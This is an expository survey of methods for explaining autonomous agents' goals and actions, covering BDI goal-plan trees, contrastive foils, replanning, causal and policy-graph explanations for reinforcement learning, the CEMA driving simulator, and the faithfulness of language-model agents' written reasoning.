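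Rostamigiv and Khan list several other limitations. They assume that every action has one fixed outcome, that everyone can observe it, and that the order of actions is known. The assumption that matters most for operators is that agents always agree to requests, because it means a request is enough to explain an intention. If a drone could refuse, the explanation would also have to include the beliefs and valuings that led it to agree.

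### Which record can answer which question

Langley and colleagues start from what a supervisor would want to know after an agent has carried out a long mission with little or no contact. Their example is a military robot in a debriefing. They think this is much harder than explaining single choices as they come up, as a recommender system does. Besides using familiar concepts, the robot should be able to:

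- give the alternatives it considered while planning, what it expected from each, and why it chose one of them;
- report what it did at different levels of detail, and relate this to its goals and plans;
- explain how events departed from the plan; and
- explain how it adapted, and why.

Langley and colleagues describe agents from 1994 and 2004, for simulated air combat and small military units, that could do part of this. The agents recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what they would have done otherwise. They mostly reacted to events using built-in knowledge and didn't generate their own plans. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all their requirements.

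The table compares the kinds of record by what they contain, without assuming that anyone adds further information.

| What the supervisor asks for | Causal plan graph | Causal links | Goal-plan tree and record of a run | Action history with intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | No | No | Yes, if they are in the tree | Only goals that the agent gave up |
| Several levels of detail | Yes | Only with a task hierarchy | Yes | No |
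| Departures from the plan | No | Only which later steps a known failure affects | Yes, as failed steps | Events, but no plan to compare them with |
| Adaptation | No | No | Yes, as a switch to another option | Yes, as changes of intention |

The goal-plan tree does best here, largely because programmers write all the agent's options into it in advance. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember a search through thousands of possible plans. But the tree can't show an alternative that no programmer thought of, and it covers what the agent expected from each option only if someone has added labels such as quality and cost. A planner that invents its own plans would have to save the options it rejected. Langley and colleagues recommend doing this in an *episodic memory* that stores the states, actions and values the agent considered, and its reasons for selecting some over others. At the dock,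 such a memory could include the failed attempt to plan a movement for the left arm, which the causal plan graph leaves out.

The causal plan graph is about as good as the tree for reports at several levels of detail, because both run from broad goals down to single actions. Different people may need different levels. Yan, Burattini and colleagues note in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* that explanation research has mainly aimed to increase end users' trust and understanding, while their framework is also meant for engineers. A developer looking for a fault may need to know the individual plan the agent selected, while a supervisor may only want to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

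Explaining a departure from the plan requires a record of what happened as well as what the agent planned. Katz's graph contains the states the robot expected, so it doesn't change if a drive slips out of the gripper. With an added log of sensor readings, a program could find the first state that differed from the plan. Explaining departures is simpler with a goal-plan tree, because BDI agents commonly handle failures by a fixed procedure. When an action fails, the sequence it belongs to fails too, and so does any larger sequence containing that one, until the failure reaches a goal that offers a choice. The agent then tries another option, if one is available.

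Winikoff and colleagues use this procedure to explain adaptation. In their example, Jo sets out for Ann's office to get coffee, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time he arrives. That plan fails, so he goes to the shop. The explanation for going to the shop is that he had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had already tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's machine. The program reports the failed plan separately from the ordinary reasons. The explanation doesn't cover why the plan failed, because the record doesn't include Ann's meeting.

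Rostamigiv and Khan's history can explain a different kind of adaptation, in which nothing fails but new information changes what the agent intends. After the storm warning, for example, the drone gives up visiting A before trying to fly there. A goal-plan tree could represent this with a condition on the route through A, but it would record only that the condition was false, not who told the drone.

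Langley and colleagues also want agents to discuss what they would have done in other situations and to propose actions that look better in hindsight. A goal-plan tree could help with the first, because a program can change a condition, such as whether Ann is in her office, and rerun the agent's selection rule. Proposing better actions is harder, because to suggest that Jo should have phoned Ann first, the program would need an action that isn't in the tree and a way to estimate whether the call would have been worthwhile.

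## Why this action and not another

The causal chain from the green light to the removal of drive 2 would be the same whichever hand the robot used. A chain from a goal to an action shows only that the action served the goal. If another action would also have served the goal, something outside the chain must have determined the choice.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni say in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that "because it got me closer to the goal" is clearly not an answer to "why did you do that?" In their view, someone who asks this about a short plan usually has an alternative in mind, called the *foil*, which is the F in "why X instead of F?" *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) likewise separates "why is this action in the plan?", which a chain of causal links can answer, from "why not this other plan?"

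How much this matters depends on the foil. If the operator wonders why the robot removed drive 2 instead of leaving it in place, the chain answers the question well. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions. In 75 of them, the participant asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, and in 35, why it used one action rather than another. Chains suit the larger group. However, Krarup and colleagues assumed that the foil was leaving the action out whenever the participant didn't name one, so some of the 75 questions probably came from people who were thinking of a different action.

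### The foil as a filter

Winikoff starts from the reasons an agent would give for an action and removes those that don't help to explain why it didn't choose the foil. His program looks for the lowest goal in the goal-plan tree that lies above both the action and the foil, because that is where the agent chose between them. It then applies these rules:

- **Desires:** keep a goal only if it lies above the action and not above the foil.
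- **Beliefs that made the action possible:** keep the action's own preconditions, and the conditions on options that led to the action but not to the foil. Drop the preconditions of earlier actions.
- **Reasons for choosing:** keep the preferences and failed conditions that belong to the shared goal or to choices below it.

In the coffee example, the program gave six reasons why the agent got its own staff card. If someone asks why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the lowest goal the two actions share is "get a staff card", and only two of the six reasons remain.

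| Reason | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted to get kitchen coffee | No | Either card would have served this goal |
| It had its own card | Yes | Only this option needed it |
| A staff card was available | No | This was a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card the agent used |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This ruled out another source of coffee, not another card |
| It preferred getting its own card to getting a colleague's | Yes | This is the choice in question |
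| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This belongs to the choice of where to get coffee |

The answer explains rather little. Having its own card made the option possible for the system, so only the preference explains the choice. Since the program infers preferences from choices, the answer more or less restates that the system could take the option and chose to.

Winikoff justifies the rule about earlier actions by arguing that people who ask "why X and not F?" are indicating that X is the first action they didn't expect, so they don't need reasons for anything before it. This assumption is reasonable for an operator who watched from the start, but one who arrived late may be asking about the only action she saw.

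If the agent tries its options in a fixed order, the program also leaves out of the explanation any failed options that come before the foil. Suppose the agent always tries the kitchen, then Ann's office, then the shop, and ends up at the shop. If a user asks why it didn't go to the office, the program mentions that Ann was out but not that the agent had no card for the kitchen.

A foil doesn't always make the answer shorter. If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the lowest goal the two actions share is "get coffee", at the top of the tree, and all six reasons remain under Winikoff's rules. They include Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card over a colleague's. A stricter filter could drop both, since neither has anything to do with the shop.

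### When the operator names no foil

If a question names no alternative, such as "why did you get your own card?", the program keeps a reason if it would keep it for any valid foil, meaning any action that could have replaced the one in question. To avoid simulating every possible run, Winikoff tests only whether the two actions are possible first steps of different options for the same goal. For getting the agent's own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not one, because the agent would have to go there first.

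This handles the uncertainty cautiously, but it can undo the filtering. All six reasons remain when the alternative is the shop, so a question that doesn't specify an alternative also gets all six.

Taken literally, the definition also gives an empty answer to why the agent went to the kitchen. The agent had already committed itself to kitchen coffee by getting the card, so going to the kitchen is not the first step of any option and has no valid foils. A causal chain would explain this action well, since the agent went to the kitchen to get coffee there.

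### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. He based these settings on an existing tree with 22 nodes. For every action and every valid foil, he compared the number of reasons in the full and contrastive answers. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant, so the filter removed more reasons as full answers got longer. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

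A filter can't make an answer longer, so the more interesting result is that the median length of the filtered answers stayed flat as the trees grew. This is presumably because a larger tree often adds goals and choices above the point where the action and the foil separate, and these lengthen only the full answer. But every comparison in Winikoff's program had a specific foil, so the result doesn't apply to why-questions without one. The conditions in the trees were also arbitrary, so the test could count reasons but couldn't show whether the filter kept the ones an operator needs.

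### Finding what blocked the foil

Winikoff's answer can include a condition that failed, but not when or how it failed. Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, search the agent's log for that event. Their method is for agents written in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents in which each plan has a trigger, conditions and a list of steps. In their main example, a household robot's owner asks for a beer, and the robot goes to the fridge and then orders beer online. Someone asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. The program answers in four steps:

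1. It finds the plan that produced the order. This plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and no beer is available there.
2. It finds a plan that includes the foil, getting a beer. If there are several, it takes the one whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
3. It lists the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the actual plan doesn't. Here, the condition is that beer is available in the fridge.
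4. It searches backwards through the log, from the moment the agent selected the actual plan, for the last event that made each of these conditions false.

The search shows that the robot dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge when it got there. (In the printed program, the foil's plan also requires that the robot isn't already holding a beer, so step 3 should list that too. But this condition was true, so step 4 would find no event that made it false.)

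The last event isn't always informative. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a self-driving car turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. The event that blocked the right turn was the car dropping its belief that right was the chosen route, which explains little. The useful event is an earlier report of heavy traffic. The program can extend its answer back to such events, but only if the log contains enough information to connect them.

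A more serious limitation is that the foil may not have been blocked. Davies and Esfandiari note that if both plans were possible, the explanation depends on how the agent's software picks between them, and the log would have to record that. In all three of their test scenarios, some event had ruled out the foil, so the tests don't cover this case.

### Planning again with the foil

Krarup and colleagues answer contrastive questions by adding the foil as a constraint and running the planner again. If Π is the original planning problem and φ is the constraint from the operator's question, the planner solves a new problem, Π × φ. Any plan for this problem must solve Π and satisfy φ. The operator can then compare the new plan with the original and add constraints if she has more questions.

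In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets to different shelves. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can unload a pallet there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 time units, Tom sets up both shelves and then drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no obvious reason, so the operator asks why.

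To forbid this move, the program adds a fact meaning "Tom has not made this move". The fact is true at the start and becomes part of the goal, and the move makes it false, so no valid plan can include the move. In the original plan, Tom moved to let Jerry in. In the new plan, which takes 23.502 time units, Tom is in the way at shelf 1, so he has to go back and fetch the second pallet himself while Jerry waits to deliver the first.

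A causal link could also have explained this, since Tom's move frees shelf 1, which Jerry needs to be free. But the link doesn't show that there was another way to deliver the pallets, or that the alternative would have taken about 3.5 time units longer.

Sometimes the foil makes the goal impossible. When a user asks why Tom set up shelf 6 instead of loading the second pallet, the program makes Tom load the pallet at that point and plans from there. Both robots are then carrying pallets and no shelf is ready, so neither can unload, which is a good reason not to load the pallet first. But a planner may also find no plan because it ran out of time or memory, and Krarup and colleagues' program reports the failure without explaining it.

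The new plan may also be a poor version of what the operator had in mind. Suppose she asks why Tom didn't set up shelf 4. The planner sends Tom to set up shelf 4, which nobody then uses, before continuing with the original plan. The new plan takes 23.004 time units, but this only shows that a pointless detour wastes time. Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the new action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.003 time units, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, so even with this requirement the comparison can make a sensible suggestion look bad.

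Krarup and colleagues' program highlights the actions that differ between the two plans and leaves the operator to work out why the differences matter. They suggest that causal structure could help. For example, the program could explain that without action A it needed another way to make some fact true, and that action B seemed best.

The explanation is also a reconstruction. It compares the foil with the original plan, but the planner may never have evaluated the foil when it made that plan.

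The table applies the three methods to the question "why the right hand instead of the left?" at the dock.

| Method | What it needs | Answer if the left arm couldn't reach | Answer if both arms could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff's filter | A goal-plan tree, the actions performed, and which conditions held | The left arm couldn't reach | The robot preferred the right hand |
| Ex-Plan | The agent's plans and a log of its beliefs, goals, plan choices and actions | The event that showed the left arm couldn't reach | None, unless the log records how the agent chooses between possible plans |
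| Planning again | A model of the actions, a planner, and a measure of how good a plan is | The planner finds no plan that uses the left hand, or only a worse one | How much better or worse the plan with the left hand would be |

### Answering the wrong question

When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly said, "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. A system that picks its own foil (the alternative it compares its action to) can likewise answer a different question from the one it was asked.

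Winikoff suspects that this happened in his experiment with people. In one scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula when the first side is ready. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which makes sense if the foil is flipping the pancake by throwing it. But someone asking why the robot flipped it at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed that reason. Participants preferred the full explanation.

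The same problem may explain why participants also preferred the full explanation in another scenario. A rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone flew there instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. Most people would probably wonder why it wasn't guiding the responder, but the explanation left out the reason, which was the low battery.

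*A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes two simple rules for guessing the foil. In the first, the foil is the absence of the action. This would have worked for Sutton and probably for the pancake, but not for a question about which hand the robot used. In the second, the foil is what normally happens, which for the drone would presumably be guiding the responder.

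Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people guess the foil of a why-question, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories, each with three possible foils. One group read a why-question about an event in each story and guessed the questioner's foil. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

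In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and opening the window won't help much. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to do something. But once Sally opens the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. A system that guesses foils (the alternatives people have in mind when they ask why) should therefore consider both the action taken and what an observer would have predicted beforehand.

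Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the foil people picked most often in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models did so in six and five, about as many as expected from random guessing. Newer models may do better, but people didn't always agree on the foil.

Winikoff advises letting operators state the foil themselves. They can only do this if they know what the robot could have done and what its actions are called, so an interface could offer the valid foils as a menu. When the system has to guess the foil, it should at least include it in the answer. "I used the spatula instead of throwing the pancake because I have a spatula" may still answer the wrong question, but the operator can see that and ask again.

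## Agents that keep no record of their goals

A robot could also learn to maintain the dock by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns a policy, which takes the current state and returns an action. Such a robot might remove drive 2 as reliably as Katz's does, but it would store no intention to empty the slot. A *model-free* agent also doesn't learn how its actions change the world, so a program can't recover causal links by looking up the actions' preconditions and effects.

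The reward is a poor substitute for a record of the agent's goals. It shows what the designer wanted, but the agent may have learned only part of the task or kept habits from its early attempts. People who watch the agent usually guess its goals instead. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and leaves. An observer may conclude that its battery is low, because that would be a sensible reason to leave. The guess may be right, but it is based on what a person would do in the robot's place.

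Any causal chain for an agent that keeps no record of its goals is a reconstruction, and it can be a false explanation even if every link is a true statement about the world. For example, removing drive 2 empties the slot, but that doesn't show that the empty slot influenced the policy's choice.

*Task prediction* is one way to check a reconstruction. It tests whether the model behind the explanations can predict what the agent will do next. A model that often predicts wrongly can't be a good account of the agent's choices, but even one that predicts well may use different rules from the agent's, because different rules can produce the same action in every state tested.

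### Causal models and opportunity chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains agents' actions with an *action influence model*. Like the models used to define actual causation, it consists of variables and equations, but each equation is associated with a particular action. The paper's main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. The number of allied units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only through the action of training marines.

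The method has three steps:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which actions.
2. While the agent trains, the program saves what it did and how the state changed, and fits the equations to these data by regression.
3. When someone asks about an action, the program follows the graph from that action to the variables that bring reward. It reports the first and last links of this chain and leaves out the middle.

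To answer a why-not question, the program compares the chain for the actual action with the chain for the alternative. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model it would need three before barracks became the better choice. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

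Madumal and colleagues tested the models on StarCraft II and five standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. To predict the agent's next action, the program finds the equation whose variable would change most and picks the corresponding action. This assumes that the agent will do whatever has the greatest effect. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in a walking task, where the model can't accurately represent the agent's continuous movements.

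However, the equations describe the game, not the agent. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that the earlier explanations show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots at random would get the same sensible-sounding explanation.

The follow-up therefore adds a *surrogate policy*, a simpler policy that imitates the agent's. It is a decision tree, which picks an action by checking a few conditions in the state, such as whether there are more than two barracks. The program trains the tree on states and the actions the agent took in them. To explain an action, it follows the tree to that action and collects the variables checked along the way. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, it changes these variables slightly until the tree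 switches to the alternative. In one case the agent has three barracks, and the tree would switch from building a depot to building barracks if the agent had two or fewer.

The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's action. For the causal models, it gives the best result from three ways of fitting the equations. The small trees have only as many endpoints as the agent has actions.

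| Problem | Possible actions | Causal model | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small trees predict the agent's actions more accurately than the causal models on every problem, though only barely in Lunar Lander, where they get more than a quarter of the actions wrong. The unlimited trees do better than the causal models on every problem except StarCraft II. When a tree predicts a different action from the one the agent took, the tree's questions can't explain the agent's action. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most frequent action, so it is hard to tell how impressive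 97.4% is.

Another drawback of the small trees is that each action has a single endpoint, so the program always finds the same variables on the path to it. If an agent sometimes attacks because its army is strong and sometimes because the enemy is about to overrun it, both attacks will get the same kind of explanation.

Combining the tree with the causal graph can also remove part of the reason. In the follow-up's example, the agent builds a depot, and the tree alone gives two facts, that the agent has four allied units and one barracks. The program drops the barracks because they aren't on the causal chain from building a depot to winning the game. But the path through the tree to the depot includes a test on barracks. A fact can matter to a choice without being part of what the chosen action achieves, as when the coffee-drinking agent went elsewhere because Ann was absent. The filter makes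 the causal story tidier, but it removes part of the only available evidence about the choice.

The last addition is *opportunity chains*, which have the form "A enables B and B causes C". For instance, building barracks enables the agent to train marines, which can then destroy enemy units. Madumal and colleagues added these chains because people who wrote their own explanations of the agent often mentioned a later action. A planner could find the later action from its preconditions, but a model-free agent has no preconditions to use, so the program trains a small neural network to predict the next action on the same causal chain.

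In the example, the agent trains a marine, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack. (The 18 is puzzling, because the worked example compares the actual 10 units with an alternative value of 5.)

This is probably a good explanation of how to play the game, but as an account of the agent's purpose it has the same weakness as a causal link. The network learns what usually comes next, which may be a repair, such as refilling the fridge after serving the coke, rather than the agent's goal.

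The approach also depends on a graph that a person has to draw, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as its shortcoming. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a program that learns the graph from data and estimates how strongly each action affects each variable, though a person must still define the environment's variables beforehand. A learned graph would save work and might correct a designer's mistakes about the game, but it would still describe the game rather than the agent.

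### Policy graphs with intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues start from the agent's behaviour, so their program needs no access to the policy or the reward. It describes each state by a few facts and counts, over many runs, how often the agent visits each state, takes each action there, and reaches each next state. The result is a *policy graph*, whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions with their observed probabilities.

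A person then lists desires the agent might have. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that the agent would perform in them. For the cleaning robot, S_d could be all states in which its battery is low and it is next to the charger, and a_d would be docking. The agent's *intention* to fulfil the desire from state s is the probability that it will get to such a state and perform the action:

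I_d(s) = Σ P(τ) · P(a_d | last state of τ)

The sum covers every path τ from s to a state in S_d. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(τ) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ)

Suppose the cleaning robot heads for the charger 80% of the time when its battery is low, reaches it in 90% of those cases, and then always docks. If there is no other route to docking, its intention to charge is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. In a real graph the paths can loop forever, so the program works backwards from S_d and stops when the remaining probabilities are negligible. The calculation assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state.

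A low probability isn't much of a commitment, so the user sets a threshold C. The program attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues then measure two things:

- **Interpretability** is the share of the time the agent spends in states where the program attributes the intention: Σ P(s), summed over those states.
- **Reliability** is the average probability that the agent will fulfil the intention, given that the program attributes it: Σ I_d(s) · P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over the same states.

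Raising C makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Letting the user set this trade-off explicitly is an advantage over a program that always produces a reason.

Researchers tested the method on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. Agents that picked actions at random scored very poorly on the measures, which suggests that the method doesn't find intentions in all behavior. In one state, a trained agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. The method calculates its intention to serve as 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. The program's explanation for why the agent interacts with the pot is that doing so increases its intention to serve by 0.08.

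In the state with the low starting value, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the other cook is often close to the dishes and may be about to take one. The agent abandons serving in 49.5% of cases, and the researchers conclude that it does so to let its partner serve. The graph supports the percentage, but the motive is again a person's interpretation.

The rule for answering why-questions has an odd consequence. The program first checks whether an action raises the expected intention:

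Σ P(s′ | a, s) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

But I_d(s) is an average over everything the agent does in state s. If the agent always takes the same action there, the difference is zero, unless that action itself fulfils the desire. The check therefore shows whether an action serves the desire better than the agent's average choice in that state, and it can't explain the agent's most consistent habits. An action passes a second check if it has some chance of leading to a state with an equal or higher intention. This check covers those habits, but many actions that have little to do with the desire also pass it.

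### Policy graphs for driving

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They described the vehicle's state by 11 facts, such as its speed, its lane position, and whether pedestrians were ahead. They also listed safe desires, such as keeping to the lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. The table gives some results for a threshold of 0.5.

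| Desire | Share of the time attributed | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire on the list | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

The program calculates the 92.0% from the same graph it uses to attribute the intentions, so the figure is not an independent test. It is also an average over only the states that passed the threshold, so it could never be lower than 50%. A stronger test would be to build the graph from some scenes and check its predictions on the others.

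Much of the 75.7% comes from lane keeping, the only desire that the program attributes often. The vehicle fulfils this desire by going straight, accelerating or braking while moving forward in its lane, so "The vehicle intends to keep to its lane" does little more than describe ordinary driving.

Some of the unsafe desires are omissions described as goals. For example, the vehicle counts as ignoring pedestrians if there are pedestrians ahead and it continues at medium or high speed without braking. This behaviour is worth flagging for a safety review, but it can occur without any intention to ignore pedestrians, as when a driver passes someone on the far side of the road.

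The clearest failure occurs when another car cuts in without signalling while the vehicle is changing lanes, and the vehicle brakes. The program's explanation is that braking furthers a lane change to the left, since it has a 20% chance of increasing that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vehicle was more likely avoiding a collision, which wasn't on their list of desires. The program can explain actions only by desires that someone has thought to list. Requiring a minimum increase would at least have let it report that no listed desire explains the braking.

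In the same scene, the intention to change lanes appeared in the graph only after the vehicle had begun to do so. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the map, which was missing part of a lane divider. They could do this because every number in the graph comes from particular observations, which is a strength of the method. In the night scenes, the program never attributed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. This might be due to a fault in detecting or labelling signs at night, or the night routes may not have had any stop signs.

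Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out a deeper problem with the intention value, which mixes what the agent is trying to do with what is easy to achieve. A car on a one-way road with no exits will almost certainly reach the end, so its intention to do so is close to 1 whatever the driver wants. She proposes comparing the value with a *potential intention*, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil a given desire. An agent with an intention of 0.5 may be doing all it can if the potential is also 0.5, but is clearly doing other things if the potential is 1. Montese also wants to work out which desires take priority over others, so that a program could explain that a vehicle gave up changing lanes for safety. Both ideas are work in progress.

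Neither change would separate intended effects from side effects. Suppose the robot that serves coke does so on nine out of ten requests, always refills the fridge afterwards, and never refills it otherwise. If someone lists refilling as a desire, the intention to refill is 0.9 after a request and 1 after the robot has served the coke. The program would explain that the robot served the coke to further its intention to refill the fridge. The potential intention is also 1, so the robot would seem to be pursuing the refill almost as hard as it could.

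The method therefore shows a pattern in the agent's behaviour and measures how dependable the pattern is, which helps an operator predict what the agent will do next. The prediction "it is about to serve the soup" needs much less evidence than the explanation "it picked up the dish in order to serve the soup".

### Simulating what else could have happened

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that explains the decisions of a self-driving car. CEMA looks for causes by running the agent again in slightly different circumstances. It needs a simulator that can predict how the car and the surrounding traffic might behave, but it does not need a causal graph.

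In their main example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA then works as follows:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible continuations from there. The other vehicles behave differently in different continuations, and the car responds to them, so it changes lanes in some and not in others.
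3. To find the purpose, it compares the average results with and without a lane change. The results it considers are the components of the car's reward, including travel time, acceleration and collisions. Here the largest difference is in travel time.
4. To find the circumstances that led to the decision, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car will change lanes. The features with the most weight count as the most important causes.

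CEMA's answer is that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why, the next answers are that the other vehicle will be slower, and then that it will slow down and turn right. If the passenger asks what would have happened if the other vehicle hadn't cut in, the answer is that the passenger's car would have gone straight on.

Step 4 follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes that go together with the outcome most consistently. For this step, CEMA goes further back, to before the car's previous action. It also separates what the other vehicles did before the lane change from what they did during and after it. Otherwise, a feature that makes the lane change more likely at one time and less likely at another could appear to have no effect.

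Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios and found that the causes it identified agreed with explanations published by the developers of the car's planner. CEMA still found the main causes when they increased the traffic in the first scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave it 180 features to choose from. The results also changed little with fewer simulations or worse predictions of other drivers' behavior. But the tests did not vary the copy of the car's own planner. If CEMA simulated an agent with a rough imitation of its policy, the explanation could be consistent but describe the imitation rather than the agent.

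The purposes CEMA can give are more trustworthy than those in a policy graph, because they come from what the planner optimises. An empty fridge would appear among them only if emptying it earned a reward. This advantage depends on the agent's reward having meaningful parts. Unlike a typical black box, the car's planner also has an explicit destination and compares possible manoeuvres by simulating them. A program could save those comparisons as the planner makes them and use them as a recorded explanation, whereas CEMA runs new simulations afterwards.

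The causes in step 4 are correlations across simulated worlds in which the other vehicles' behaviour varies largely at random, so they are better evidence of causation than correlations in ordinary driving data. But CEMA could still mistake an effect for a cause when it considers events during and after the lane change. For example, if a simulated driver brakes because the car has moved in front of him, his braking will also correlate with lane changes.

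The answers also depend on how much the simulated worlds differ. If the car changes lanes in all 100, CEMA has no cases without a lane change for comparison. At the dock, if a robot always removes a faulty drive, CEMA would need some simulations with a healthy drive to find that the fault mattered. To answer the question about the right hand, it would need simulations that vary the positions of the slots and arms. If the robot then used its right hand only when its left arm couldn't reach, CEMA would have found the reason that Katz's chain leaves out.

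CEMA can also answer questions about safety. In one scenario, a passenger asks whether entering a junction without stopping could have caused a collision. CEMA answers that it wouldn't have, because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. Wachowiak and colleagues found that operators want this kind of assurance, but 100 simulations are too few to give it. If one continuation in a thousand ended in a crash, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 100 did.

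### Agents that write down their reasons

An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. At the dock, it might write that slot 2 has to be empty before the spare can go in, and then issue the command to remove drive 2. This looks much like Katz's record, with a goal, an intention and an action in the right order.

A hierarchical planner queues an action only because it is breaking down a particular intention. A language model, by contrast, produces both the sentence about the slot and the command by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The sentence comes first and is part of the input the model uses to produce the command, so it may well influence the command. But this isn't guaranteed, because something else in the input could have been enough to produce the command, and the sentence may merely be consistent with it.

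Montese argues that training a model on next-word prediction, rather than on the meaning of language, limits how reliably an explanation by purposes can connect its inputs to its outputs. She leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents with such components. The training method alone doesn't seem to settle this. Nobody trains a StarCraft agent to have intentions either, and experiments can test whether a stated reason affects an action.

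One such experiment is to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same. Suppose the text is changed to state that slot 2 is already empty. If the agent no longer removes the drive, the stated reason made a difference. If it removes the drive anyway, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause. A second experiment is to change something the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the agent's instructions include an example in which a robot uses its right hand. If the agent switches hands when the example does, but always writes that the right hand is closer, its explanation has left out a cause. The same reasoning can pass the first test and fail the second, because a stated reason can be only one of several causes.

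A policy graph can add a check on commitment because it needs only observations. An operator could take all the runs in which the agent wrote that it was removing a drive to make room for a spare, and count how often it then inserted one. If it rarely did, the sentence was a poor guide to what the agent was doing. A high rate would make the sentence useful for prediction, but wouldn't show that the sentence caused the agent's actions.

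Reasons that a model gives afterwards need more caution. If an operator asks why it removed the drive, the model writes a new explanation, and it may not have access to its earlier reasoning or the log of its actions. Wachowiak and colleagues expect confabulation in this situation. Gyevnar and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to explain their driving scenarios and dropped it because its answers were inconsistent and only sometimes correct. That was an early version, and it was explaining another system's decisions. Newer models can probably give more coherent accounts, but coherence also makes false accounts harder to recognise.

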